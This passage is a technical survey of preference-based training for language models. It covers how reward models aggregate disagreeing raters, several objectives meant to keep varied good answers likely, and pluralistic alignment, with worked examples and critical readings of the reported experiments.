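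The method fails when applied directly to text. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns every string of tokens the same probability. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if gibberish scored 20 points less than sensible text, making each string about 500 million times less likely, there are so many gibberish strings that together they would still be far more likely than the sensible ones. In experiments, OPT's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Llama's perplexity rose much less, but when the model was asked why birds migrate, it repeated a sentence and then wrote "thank" over and over.

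The practical version, conditional preference matching, applies the entropy term only to responses that have a probability of at least α under the reference model. Less likely responses incur the ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1, which keeps gibberish rare. Among responses above the threshold, the optimum still matches the reward model's proportions.

Xiao and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most three whole responses to a prompt can each have a probability of at least 0.3, so the experiments probably applied the threshold to individual tokens. If so, the guarantee of matching would not carry over directly to whole responses.

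They trained both models on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then used KL divergence to measure how far each model's relative probabilities for two responses were from the reward model's preference. For Llama at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57, or by 29%. For OPT at β = 0.1, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68, or by 41%.

The paper's abstract describes these gains as better alignment with human preferences, but no people judged the results. The remaining mismatch is also large. A model that always chose one of two responses would score 1.57 if the reward model gave that response only a 21% chance of being preferred. The experiments also divide the rewards by β before the comparison, so at β = 0.1 the reward gaps the model had to match were ten times as large, which turns a 60/40 preference into 98/2. Xiao and colleagues argue that the rescaled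 rewards may be closer to people's true preferences, but if the original rewards were accurate, the 41% gain measures how much closer the model came to an exaggerated version of the majority preference.

Entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 in the Llama comparison, although the method adds entropy to the objective. These values are probably averages per token. Responses grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so the total entropy of a response may still have risen.

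### What pooled comparisons measure

Preference matching assumes that the reward model's probabilities are worth matching. Those probabilities leave out hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

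A reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks responses by their Borda count, the score used in an eighteenth-century voting rule, if the data are unlimited, the pairs are chosen at random and the model can give every response any score. A response's Borda count here is its average chance of beating the other responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so the rewards must put the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

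With more than two responses, the majority's favourite therefore does not always win. If 55 raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others by 55 to 45, but B beats C by 100 to 0. The Borda counts are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. B's fitted reward is about 0.53 higher than A's, which at β = 0.1 makes B about 200 times as likely as A, although most raters prefer A.

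Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours compromises that few people strongly reject, which critics say rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. In the example, B is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, but A would have won if raters had compared only A and B, without C. Adding near-copies of an existing response can also change the rewards, a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

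Small choices in data handling can reverse the outcome too. Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it defeats. Under that rule, A would win. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 55 who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.45 and A would win with 0.55.

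The most serious omission is how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from seeing it mentioned, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of users prefer replies without it. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would mention it about once in a million replies.

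Pooled comparisons rank responses by average benefit if hidden context affects every response in the same random way, as when raters make unbiased mistakes. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure can always recover that ranking, even from unlimited comparisons. They do not consider this purely a defect, because a system that gave full weight to intense preferences could serve the people with the most extreme views.

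They also measured the effect of hidden context in Bai and colleagues' data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response, and a wide range indicates disagreement. Ranking responses by the low end of one version's range reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This ranking method suits safety, but on questions of values it would penalise every response that people disagree about.

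### One reward for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They assume that each group of raters follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features of a response. If φ is the list of weights fitted to everyone and φᵤ the list that fits group u, then:

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / (4D)

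Here ηᵤ is the group's share of the data, and D limits the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preference probabilities. For the same ε and D, the minimum error is four times as large for a group that supplies 20% of the data as for one that supplies 80%. A second theorem extends this to the trained model, giving a minimum for how far it falls short, by group u's own standard, of a model trained for that group alone. This minimum is proportional to 1/β², so a weaker penalty increases it.

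"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the loss it measures comes from sharing a model as well as from using one reward. If one group wants long answers and another wants short ones, no shared model can serve both as well as separate models would, however many rewards the developer fits.

The experiments are stronger evidence against using a single reward, because one model could have satisfied everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews using preferences from two artificial groups. One group, which supplied 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews of any length, and the other wanted short reviews of any tone. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, but RLHF with one reward produced positive reviews that were too long. The paper's method, which fits a reward to each group and improves the model for whichever group is worst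 off, produced reviews that were both short and positive.

In a second test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy for the second fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. Both tests used groups with sharply defined preferences, which real raters may not have.

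### Distortion

Even a developer who wants only to maximise average utility across users can train a policy that falls short of the best achievable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. If a method has a distortion of 2, the policy it trains could provide only half the average utility of the best policy.

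They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A parameter, here called s, sets how reliably users choose the response they value more. At s = 5, a user prefers a response worth 1 to a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. The analysis covers one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can represent any distribution. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

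(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5 this is 2.5. The reason is that choices reveal how strongly users prefer a response only up to a point. Suppose a fifth of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. In comparisons with any other response, a wins almost exactly half the time, so all responses look equally good in the data. But a's average utility is 0.20, while the others average only 0.08.

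Without a limit on distance from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that lower bound, or 6.4 at s = 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with s. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c that the reference model almost never writes, so the limit restricts the trained model to a and b. At s = 10, for example, nearly everyone might value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Those few users make b beat c slightly more often than a does (0.025% of the time against 0.022%), so b gets the higher reward. The trained model can then shift almost entirely to b, even though b's average utility is about 1/500 of a's.

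A real reward model could hardly detect so small a difference in win rates, so this case warns of what the method permits rather than predicting what will happen. It also requires raters to compare responses very different from those the reference model writes. It is not known whether exponential distortion can occur when the compared responses match the reference model's. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against any rival policy without fitting a reward, achieves the lowest possible distortion in both settings. Halpern and colleagues also describe results showing that, under further assumptions, two comparisons from each rater reveal enough about the mix of preferences to optimise other goals.

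### Should a model match the split?

When each person receives one answer and the model knows nothing about them, it pleases the most users on a matter of taste by always giving the majority's choice. Suppose 60% prefer the police joke and 40% the therapy joke. A model that always tells the police joke gives 60% of users their favourite, while one that tells each joke in proportion to its popularity does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Average utility doesn't favour the proportional model either, because a mixture of responses can never have a higher average than the best response in it. The case for serving the majority is weaker when the minority cares more, as with the Pell Grant.

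Matching the split in people's preferences is more appealing when variety is valuable in itself, such as when someone asks for a second joke. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that readers like almost equally. Using one of them almost every time makes writing more uniform and benefits nobody. But if variety is the goal, there is no particular reason to match a 60/40 split, and an even split might be better.

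Xiao and colleagues defend matching with the example of a restaurant chain that must choose between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80. The owner does need that information, and a reply could state it directly. A model that recommends the vegan dish with 90% probability does not provide it, because the owner sees only one recommendation and not the probability behind it.

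On contested values, the argument for matching is that a model's answers can influence public opinion. If millions of people ask how to reduce inequality and all hear the same proposal, a modest majority among raters could become a much larger one among the public. Random answers in proportion to opinion would avoid that, but each person would still hear only one view, chosen by chance. The proportions would also be those of the raters, and InstructGPT had only about 40. A model also shouldn't act on every minority preference. If 5% of raters preferred a reply that helped with a serious crime, a matching model would give that help in one of every 20 replies to the request.

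Amplification in effect turns training into a majority vote, which is most useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. If 30% of raters wrongly prefer Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that matches rater preferences gives that answer 30% of the time, while the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives it about once in 5,000 replies. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the data they used, much of it thought to be random error. They suggest this as one reason their models did better with some overweighting of the majority than with full proportionality. Amplification also entrenches an error when most raters share it. If 60% believed a popular myth, the optimal model at the same β would repeat it 98% of the time.

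Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. That restriction removes the Sydney problem, but someone has to sort the prompts, and people disagree about which questions are matters of opinion.

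## Objectives that keep several good answers likely

Researchers have proposed many training objectives meant to keep several good answers likely. Some use a different divergence as the penalty. Others change the weight on entropy, change the rewards, or reward diversity directly. To compare them, suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, and the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%. Under the standard objective, the exact solution keeps this 90/10 split whatever the value of β.

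### Other divergences

Reverse and forward KL belong to a larger family called f-divergences. Each member uses a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to measure how far the policy is from the reference model:

D_f(π, πref) = average of f(π(y)/πref(y)), with y drawn from πref

The function f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL used in the usual penalty, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another f-divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two.

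Two studies from 2023 brought this family to preference training. Go and colleagues trained a model to minimise an f-divergence from a target distribution, which requires the developer to specify the target and estimate its normalising constant. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, avoided both steps by using the f-divergence as the penalty in DPO. They prove that for many choices of f, the optimal policy satisfies:

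r(y) = β · f′(π(y)/πref(y)) + constant

Here f′ is the derivative of f. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so a developer can train on preference pairs as in ordinary DPO. The proof requires f′ to be undefined at zero, which excludes some divergences, such as chi-squared.

If A and B have the same reward, this approach can't change the 90/10 split between them. The formula requires f′ to have the same value for both, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. This holds for every divergence that the proof covers.

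A different divergence can still help when rewards differ slightly, as the forward KL penalty did in the earlier three-response example. The Jensen–Shannon penalty does worse than the reverse KL in that example, giving response B 9% instead of 18% at β = 0.1. It is about half as strong as the reverse KL near the reference model, but doubling β to compensate only brings B back to 18%. For responses that have become rare, its f′ is almost the same logarithm as the reverse KL's, so their probability falls exponentially as β shrinks.

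*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test with three possible answers, which simulated raters favoured in the proportions 60/30/10. With a very weak penalty, DPO, a variant called IPO, and Wang and colleagues' method with the Jensen–Shannon divergence all gave only the most favoured answer. According to Hu and colleagues, the results in *Beyond Reverse KL* show that reverse KL aligns models best, so a developer who switches divergence may lose some reward.

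Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, applied forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties to RLVR. They first had the model attempt each training problem eight times. For problems it nearly always solved, they dropped the reward and penalised only divergence from the initial model, measured on correct answers the initial model had written. For the other problems, they used the reward without a penalty.

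The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to write database queries in SQL. Bird is the benchmark it trained on, and Spider is a different one. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
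| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon on mastered problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon on all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

As the last row shows, penalising divergence on every problem gave the best pass@16 of any trained model, but single answers were worse than with GRPO on both benchmarks.

These results are weaker evidence about the choice of divergence than the paper's title suggests. With forward KL, the penalty amounts to supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers, so the method is close to the replay of old data that Ouyang and colleagues used. It also limited forgetting well. Li and colleagues tested the models on mathematics problems before and after SQL training. The average score over six tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, was 60.4 before training, 52.4 after GRPO, 48.5 with a reverse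 KL penalty, and 61.0 with the forward KL method.

### A separate weight on entropy

The KL penalty does two jobs, because it equals the policy's cross-entropy with the reference model minus the policy's own entropy. The cross-entropy part keeps the policy close to text that the reference model finds likely, and the entropy part keeps it varied. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight, in a method called Soft Preference Learning:

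maximise E[r(y)] + η · H(π) − β · H(π, πref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, πref) is the average of −log πref(y) over the policy's responses. The optimum is:

π(y) ∝ πref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η)

Setting η equal to β gives the standard objective. Setting η to twice β replaces the reference probabilities with their square roots, and the 90/10 split becomes 75/25. At ten times β, it becomes 55/45. A larger η always brings the two answers' probabilities closer but never makes them equal.

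A larger η also weakens the effect of the reward. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference among raters becomes 98/2 under the standard objective, but 88/12 with η = 0.2. Raising β to 0.2 in the standard objective would give the same 88/12 if the reference model gives the two responses equal probability. The new method therefore differs from raising β only when the reference model gives them unequal probabilities, in which case it reduces the difference.

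At η = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' proportions, apart from the remaining influence of the reference model. This is close to preference matching and has the same problem with text. Suppose the reference model has a million different bad answers, which together make up 1% of its output, and each scores one point less than the good answers. At β = 0.1, the standard objective produces a bad answer about once in two million replies. If η is raised to 0.2 and β stays at 0.1, 35% of replies are bad, because taking the square root of the reference model's probabilities increases the combined share of many very unlikely answers. Consistent with this, Slocum and colleagues found that a value of η between β and 1 worked best.

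The paper compares Soft Preference Learning with raising the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities one token at a time and can change which reply is most likely. Suppose a model chooses one opening 90% of the time, then follows it with one ending 30% of the time or one of seven others 10% of the time each. The other 10% of the time, it chooses a second opening, which has only one ending. The most likely reply has a probability of 27%, and the reply with the second opening has 10%. At a temperature of 2, these become 15% and 25%. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole replies, so in theory the best reply stays the most likely.

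The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Bai and colleagues' preference data and had it write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept calling the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 it varied the name, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code. With η at twice β, the new method also varied the names and its text broke down much less, though one published example mentions an unexplained "Brenden" halfway through. The researchers also report that the new method did better on difficult mathematics problems with repeated attempts and was better calibrated on multiple-choice tests.

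### Higher rewards for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the standard objective and change the reward. In their method, MARA, the developer chooses a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. The good answer that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer then receives the reward:

r(z) + β · (log πref(z) − log πref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the example, A is the anchor. If both answers have a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, B's new reward is 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or 1.22. The increase exactly cancels the reference model's preference for A, so the optimum is 50/50. The same calculation gives every good answer the same probability, however many there are.

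The threshold is also the method's main drawback. An answer that barely passes becomes as likely as the best one, so a low τ reduces answer quality. When the range of rewards isn't known in advance, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a high percentile of the rewards in each batch.

In the test described earlier, where many MARA runs kept the numbers 1 and 2 about equally likely, the answers were correct about as often as after ordinary training.

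The results for chat are weaker. The table compares Qwen3-1.7B before training, after GRPO and after two versions of MARA. The scores in the first column come from a second reward model that was not used in training.

| Training | Reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
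| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Quality improved more than with GRPO. But each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so even the rise from 4.01 to 4.62 could be due to chance. The embedding distance also remained lower than before training.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a model that writes molecules as text. The molecules were scored on how well they were predicted to bind to a target and how easily a chemist could make them. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for drug discovery, increased the number of distinct high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12% with the same number of evaluations. The molecules weren't more varied in overall structure, so many of the additional ones may be similar to one another.

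Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, change the reward for a different reason. They want to remove the advantage an answer gets from already being common. Suppose A and B are both correct answers, and a model gives A in 45% of its attempts, B in 5% and wrong answers in the rest. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5, and A and B each earn 0.5 more than average. But the model produces A nine times as often, so training reinforces A nine times as strongly.

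They prove that maximising average reward without a penalty makes collapse inevitable. Their conclusion that this happens whatever the regularisation goes too far, because with a KL penalty the exact solution keeps the 90/10 split. The proof is still a useful explanation of why real training runs drift towards common answers when the reward doesn't favour them.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's current probability:

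new reward = r(y) / p(y)

The reward for A becomes 2.2 and that for B becomes 20. Training now increases B's score, the number the model uses to calculate B's probability, nine times as fast as A's. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward, which gives 50/50 in the example. In practice, the program estimates p(y) as the answer's share of a group of attempts and sets a minimum for this estimate to keep the new rewards from becoming extreme.

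Sinha and colleagues tested the method with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on three kinds of puzzle whose valid answers are all known. The trained model found 43.9% of the valid causal diagrams, compared with 16.0% after GRPO. For three-dimensional block structures the figures were 90.0% and 31.6%, and for logical formulas 60.7% and 9.5%. These are the largest gains in coverage among the methods discussed here, but they depend on the settings. The 43.9% was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability. With the worst combination, the model found only 17.6%.

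The molecule results are harder to interpret. On one task with a strict threshold, inverse probability scaling found 1,580 good molecules and REINVENT found 418. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests on a task with the same name and threshold, REINVENT by itself found 1,614. Differences in set-up may explain why REINVENT's two results differ, but the fourfold improvement could be due more to a weak baseline result than to the method.

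Inverse probability scaling also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. If a model writes 16 stories and no two are identical, each has a share of 1/16, so the method multiplies every reward by the same number. GRPO then rescales the rewards within the group, which cancels the correction. To use the method on stories, a developer would first have to sort them by plot or idea.

### Matching a distribution built from the rewards

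Sinha and colleagues aim for a distribution in which probability is proportional to reward. Researchers had already pursued this goal with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step. GFlowNets are trained so that the flow of probability into each partly built object equals the flow out, and the amount reaching each finished object is proportional to its reward.

A target that makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward is much less sensitive to small reward differences than the standard one. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 get probabilities of 53% and 47%, whereas the standard objective can almost eliminate the second when β is small. But if one answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have 0.1 each, the model gives one of the mediocre answers 99% of the time. Proportional matching therefore works best when bad answers have a reward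 of exactly zero, as in RLVR.

Zhu and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2025 with FlowRL, which learns the normalising constant of a target distribution built from the rewards, then trains the policy towards that target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* points out that FlowRL still minimises a reverse KL, so it can settle on one mode if the model fails to match the whole target. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, FlowRL did no better than GRPO on two of the three puzzles and only slightly better on the third. Both criticisms come from researchers promoting a rival method.

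*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a successor called DMPO, which is meant to approximate a forward KL. For each group of sampled answers, it sets a target share for every answer:

target share of answer i = exp(rᵢ/α) / (sum of exp(rⱼ/α) over the group)

It then computes the policy's own shares from the average log probability per token. It adds the squared differences between the two sets of shares to GRPO's loss. In the running example, A and B have equal targets.

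The averaging weakens this method for long answers. If A and B are each 100 tokens long and A is nine times as likely, their average log probabilities differ by only 0.022, so the program calculates shares of 50.5% and 49.5% even though the model writes A 90% of the time. For the same reason, the paper's claim that the policy would eventually sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α) doesn't hold for long text.

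The target also assigns probability to wrong answers. At α = 1, which is within the recommended range, if only one answer in a group of eight is correct, its target share is just 28%, and the seven wrong answers share the other 72%. DMPO relies on the GRPO part of the loss to remove the wrong answers.

The experiments used problems such as finding the shortest route between cities, which have many valid solutions of varying quality. Models with 7 billion parameters were scored on how close each solution came to a conventional solver's. DMPO averaged 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4%. On mathematics tests it averaged 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL. These are useful gains, but the scores measure the quality of answers, not their variety. The researchers even report that DMPO's output had lower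 entropy than GRPO's, which they interpret as confident reasoning.

For preference data, Hu and colleagues offer a way to match the raters' proportions without fitting a reward. Their method, EXPO, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy's own probabilities. One version minimises:

average of log(1 + π(rejected)/π(preferred)) + λ · KL(πref ‖ π)

As λ approaches zero, the policy's odds of giving one response over another approach the odds that raters prefer it. If raters like A and B equally, the policy splits 50/50 between them. In the test with three answers, EXPO came close to the correct 60/30/10 split. On real preference data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with EXPO also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than models trained with DPO or IPO.

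The guarantee depends on having data that show how raters are split. Many public datasets contain only one judgement for each pair of responses, which makes every preference look unanimous. The method also compares the probabilities of whole responses, so it has the same problem with long responses that appeared in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

### Rewarding diversity directly

Other methods measure how much a model's answers differ and use that measurement in training. They have no simple formula for the final distribution, so the running example has no exact solution under them.

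Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), differs from ordinary DPO only in its choice of training pairs. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, then picks a rare, high-quality one as the preferred response and a common, low-quality one as the rejected response. DARLING, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), uses reinforcement learning and multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so a response that scores zero on either gets no reward.

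*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper from September, introduces mode-conditioned training, or MoDA. It trains one model to play six numbered roles, using instructions as bare as "You are role 3". Each role answers the same prompt, and each answer earns:

reward = quality + gate × distance to the nearest other answer + penalties

The distance comes from text embeddings. The gate is 1 if the answer reaches a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold for each prompt depends on the scores of five answers from the original model. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. A user can run the prompt under several roles to get varied answers, or leave the role out to get a single answer.

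This reward favours answers that no other role gives, rather than an even split between answers. If five roles give answer A and one gives B, only the role that gives B receives a diversity reward, because every A has a duplicate. If three roles give A and three give B, none of them receives one. The reward therefore suits brainstorming but not tasks that call for a particular distribution of answers.

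The researchers compared the methods on Qwen3-8B. The table's first column shows the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts, and the second shows the average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Training | Embedding distance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 62.9 |
| DARLING | 0.203 | 57.9 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2 |
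| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2 |

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the MoDA model gave 40. Most of the increase came from training, since adding the roles to the original model's prompt produced much less variety. The gate was also necessary, because answers given under the roles became very inaccurate when training rewarded diversity alone.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. MoDA also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU from 16% to 30%. Guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so the initial 16% probably means that the model often failed to answer in the expected format. Some of the improvement on Qwen may likewise come from better formatting. The accuracy figures come from the model without roles, so they don't measure the quality of the varied answers.

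With written reasoning switched on, MoDA's embedding distance reached 0.909, which means an average similarity of 0.09. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, which may have used a different embedding model, responses to unrelated prompts had a typical similarity of about 0.11. MoDA's answers may therefore have become less relevant to the question. On NoveltyBench, another test of creative prompts, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 while diversity tripled.

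In one published example, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*), and not all of the books were as well known as the request implies.

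### Flawed rewards, different wording and small models

Any method that makes rare good answers more likely will do the same for rare bad answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the running example has a third answer, C, which is harmful but mistakenly gets the same reward as A and B. The reference model gives it once in 1,000 replies. The table shows the exact solutions.

| Objective | A | B | C |
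|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, or another f-divergence | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Soft Preference Learning, η = 2β | 73.2% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Soft Preference Learning, η = 10β | 43.3% | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| MARA | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Reward-proportional matching | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The standard objective limits the damage from C because the reference model gives C a low probability. The other methods remove some or all of that protection because they treat low-probability answers as overlooked rather than suspect. They are therefore safest when a program can check answers exactly, and riskiest when a learned reward model judges responses to harmful requests. Sinha and colleagues advise combining greater diversity with separate checks for factual accuracy and harm.

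The methods also depend on what counts as a different answer. Suppose a model can word the police joke in 10 good ways and the therapy joke in 1,000. MARA gives each wording the same probability, so users see the therapy joke 99% of the time. Inverse probability scaling avoids this problem on puzzles because a program recognises equivalent answers.

Embeddings are an imperfect substitute for such a program, and a model trained on them may learn to increase the measured distance without making its answers differ more in meaning. MoDA's embedding distance rose to 3.7 times its original level, but its score rose by only 18% on a separate classifier trained to judge whether two responses differ in meaning. The two scales aren't directly comparable. Human judgements would make the claim that MoDA produces new ideas much more convincing.

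Nearly all of these experiments used language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, although Li and colleagues also trained one with 32 billion. Larger models may match a broad target more easily, or their answers may already be so varied that the new objective matters less. A developer would also need to know how much a new objective adds beyond a good prompt, such as verbalized sampling, before accepting its risks.

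## Objectives that represent different people's intents

A model can give many different answers and still represent only some of the people who use it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, uses the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the streets as they are. A model that wrote fifty different plans for closing streets to all cars would score well on most measures of diversity, but half the residents would not find their view in any of them. But if 95% of residents agreed on an answer, a model that nearly always gave that answer would represent them well.

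The number of ways a model words a view is also a poor guide to how many people hold it. Halpern and colleagues point out in their social-choice survey that the number of near-copies among a model's responses depends as much on how developers sample and filter them as on what people prefer.

### Three aims for one question

Pluralistic alignment aims to make models represent human disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions.

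*Overton pluralism* means a model's answer covers every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The model would set out all three positions if asked about car-free streets.

*Steerable pluralism* means that a model can faithfully adopt a perspective on request. If a user asks it to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, it should reason consistently from that priority.

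*Distributional pluralism* means a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of that population favoured many more car-free streets, 30% favoured exemptions and 20% favoured no change, the model would give those answers in the same proportions over many conversations.

A model can meet any one of these aims and fail the other two:

| Behaviour | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
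|---|---|---|---|
| Always sets out all three positions, whatever the user requests | Yes | No | No |
| Argues for any position on request, but otherwise always for more car-free streets | No | Yes | No |
| Picks one position at random in the proportions 50/30/20 and ignores requests | No | No | Yes |

Preference training may move models from expressing different views in separate answers towards combining them in one. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that aligned models write longer answers that combine information from several of the base model's samples. They argue that this, together with the removal of unhelpful text, explains most of the apparent loss of diversity. The explanation fits requests for advice, where one long answer can hold several views, but not requests for a coffee joke, where a model that tells the same joke every time leaves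 out the others.

Few researchers have tested Overton pluralism against the views of real people. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specify both an aim and a human population to measure it against, and only four of them address Overton pluralism. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, collects comments from several models, each trained to represent a community, and uses another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives.

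### Do base models represent people better?

Pretrained models usually come closer to distributional pluralism than their tuned versions do. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues compared the two on questions from international surveys and a personality test. Gemma 7B's Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after. The only exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the researchers could not confirm that the two versions were a matching pair.

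*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how researchers question the model. The study used 59 questions about the economy from a US survey. In one test, the model played a survey participant in many separate interviews, and another language model sorted its replies into the survey's answer options. In the other, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real results, which measures how much probability is misplaced and how far it has to move along the answer scale. Lower is better, and giving every option the same percentage scores 0.582.

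| Model | Interviews, base | Interviews, tuned | Estimates, base | Estimates, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

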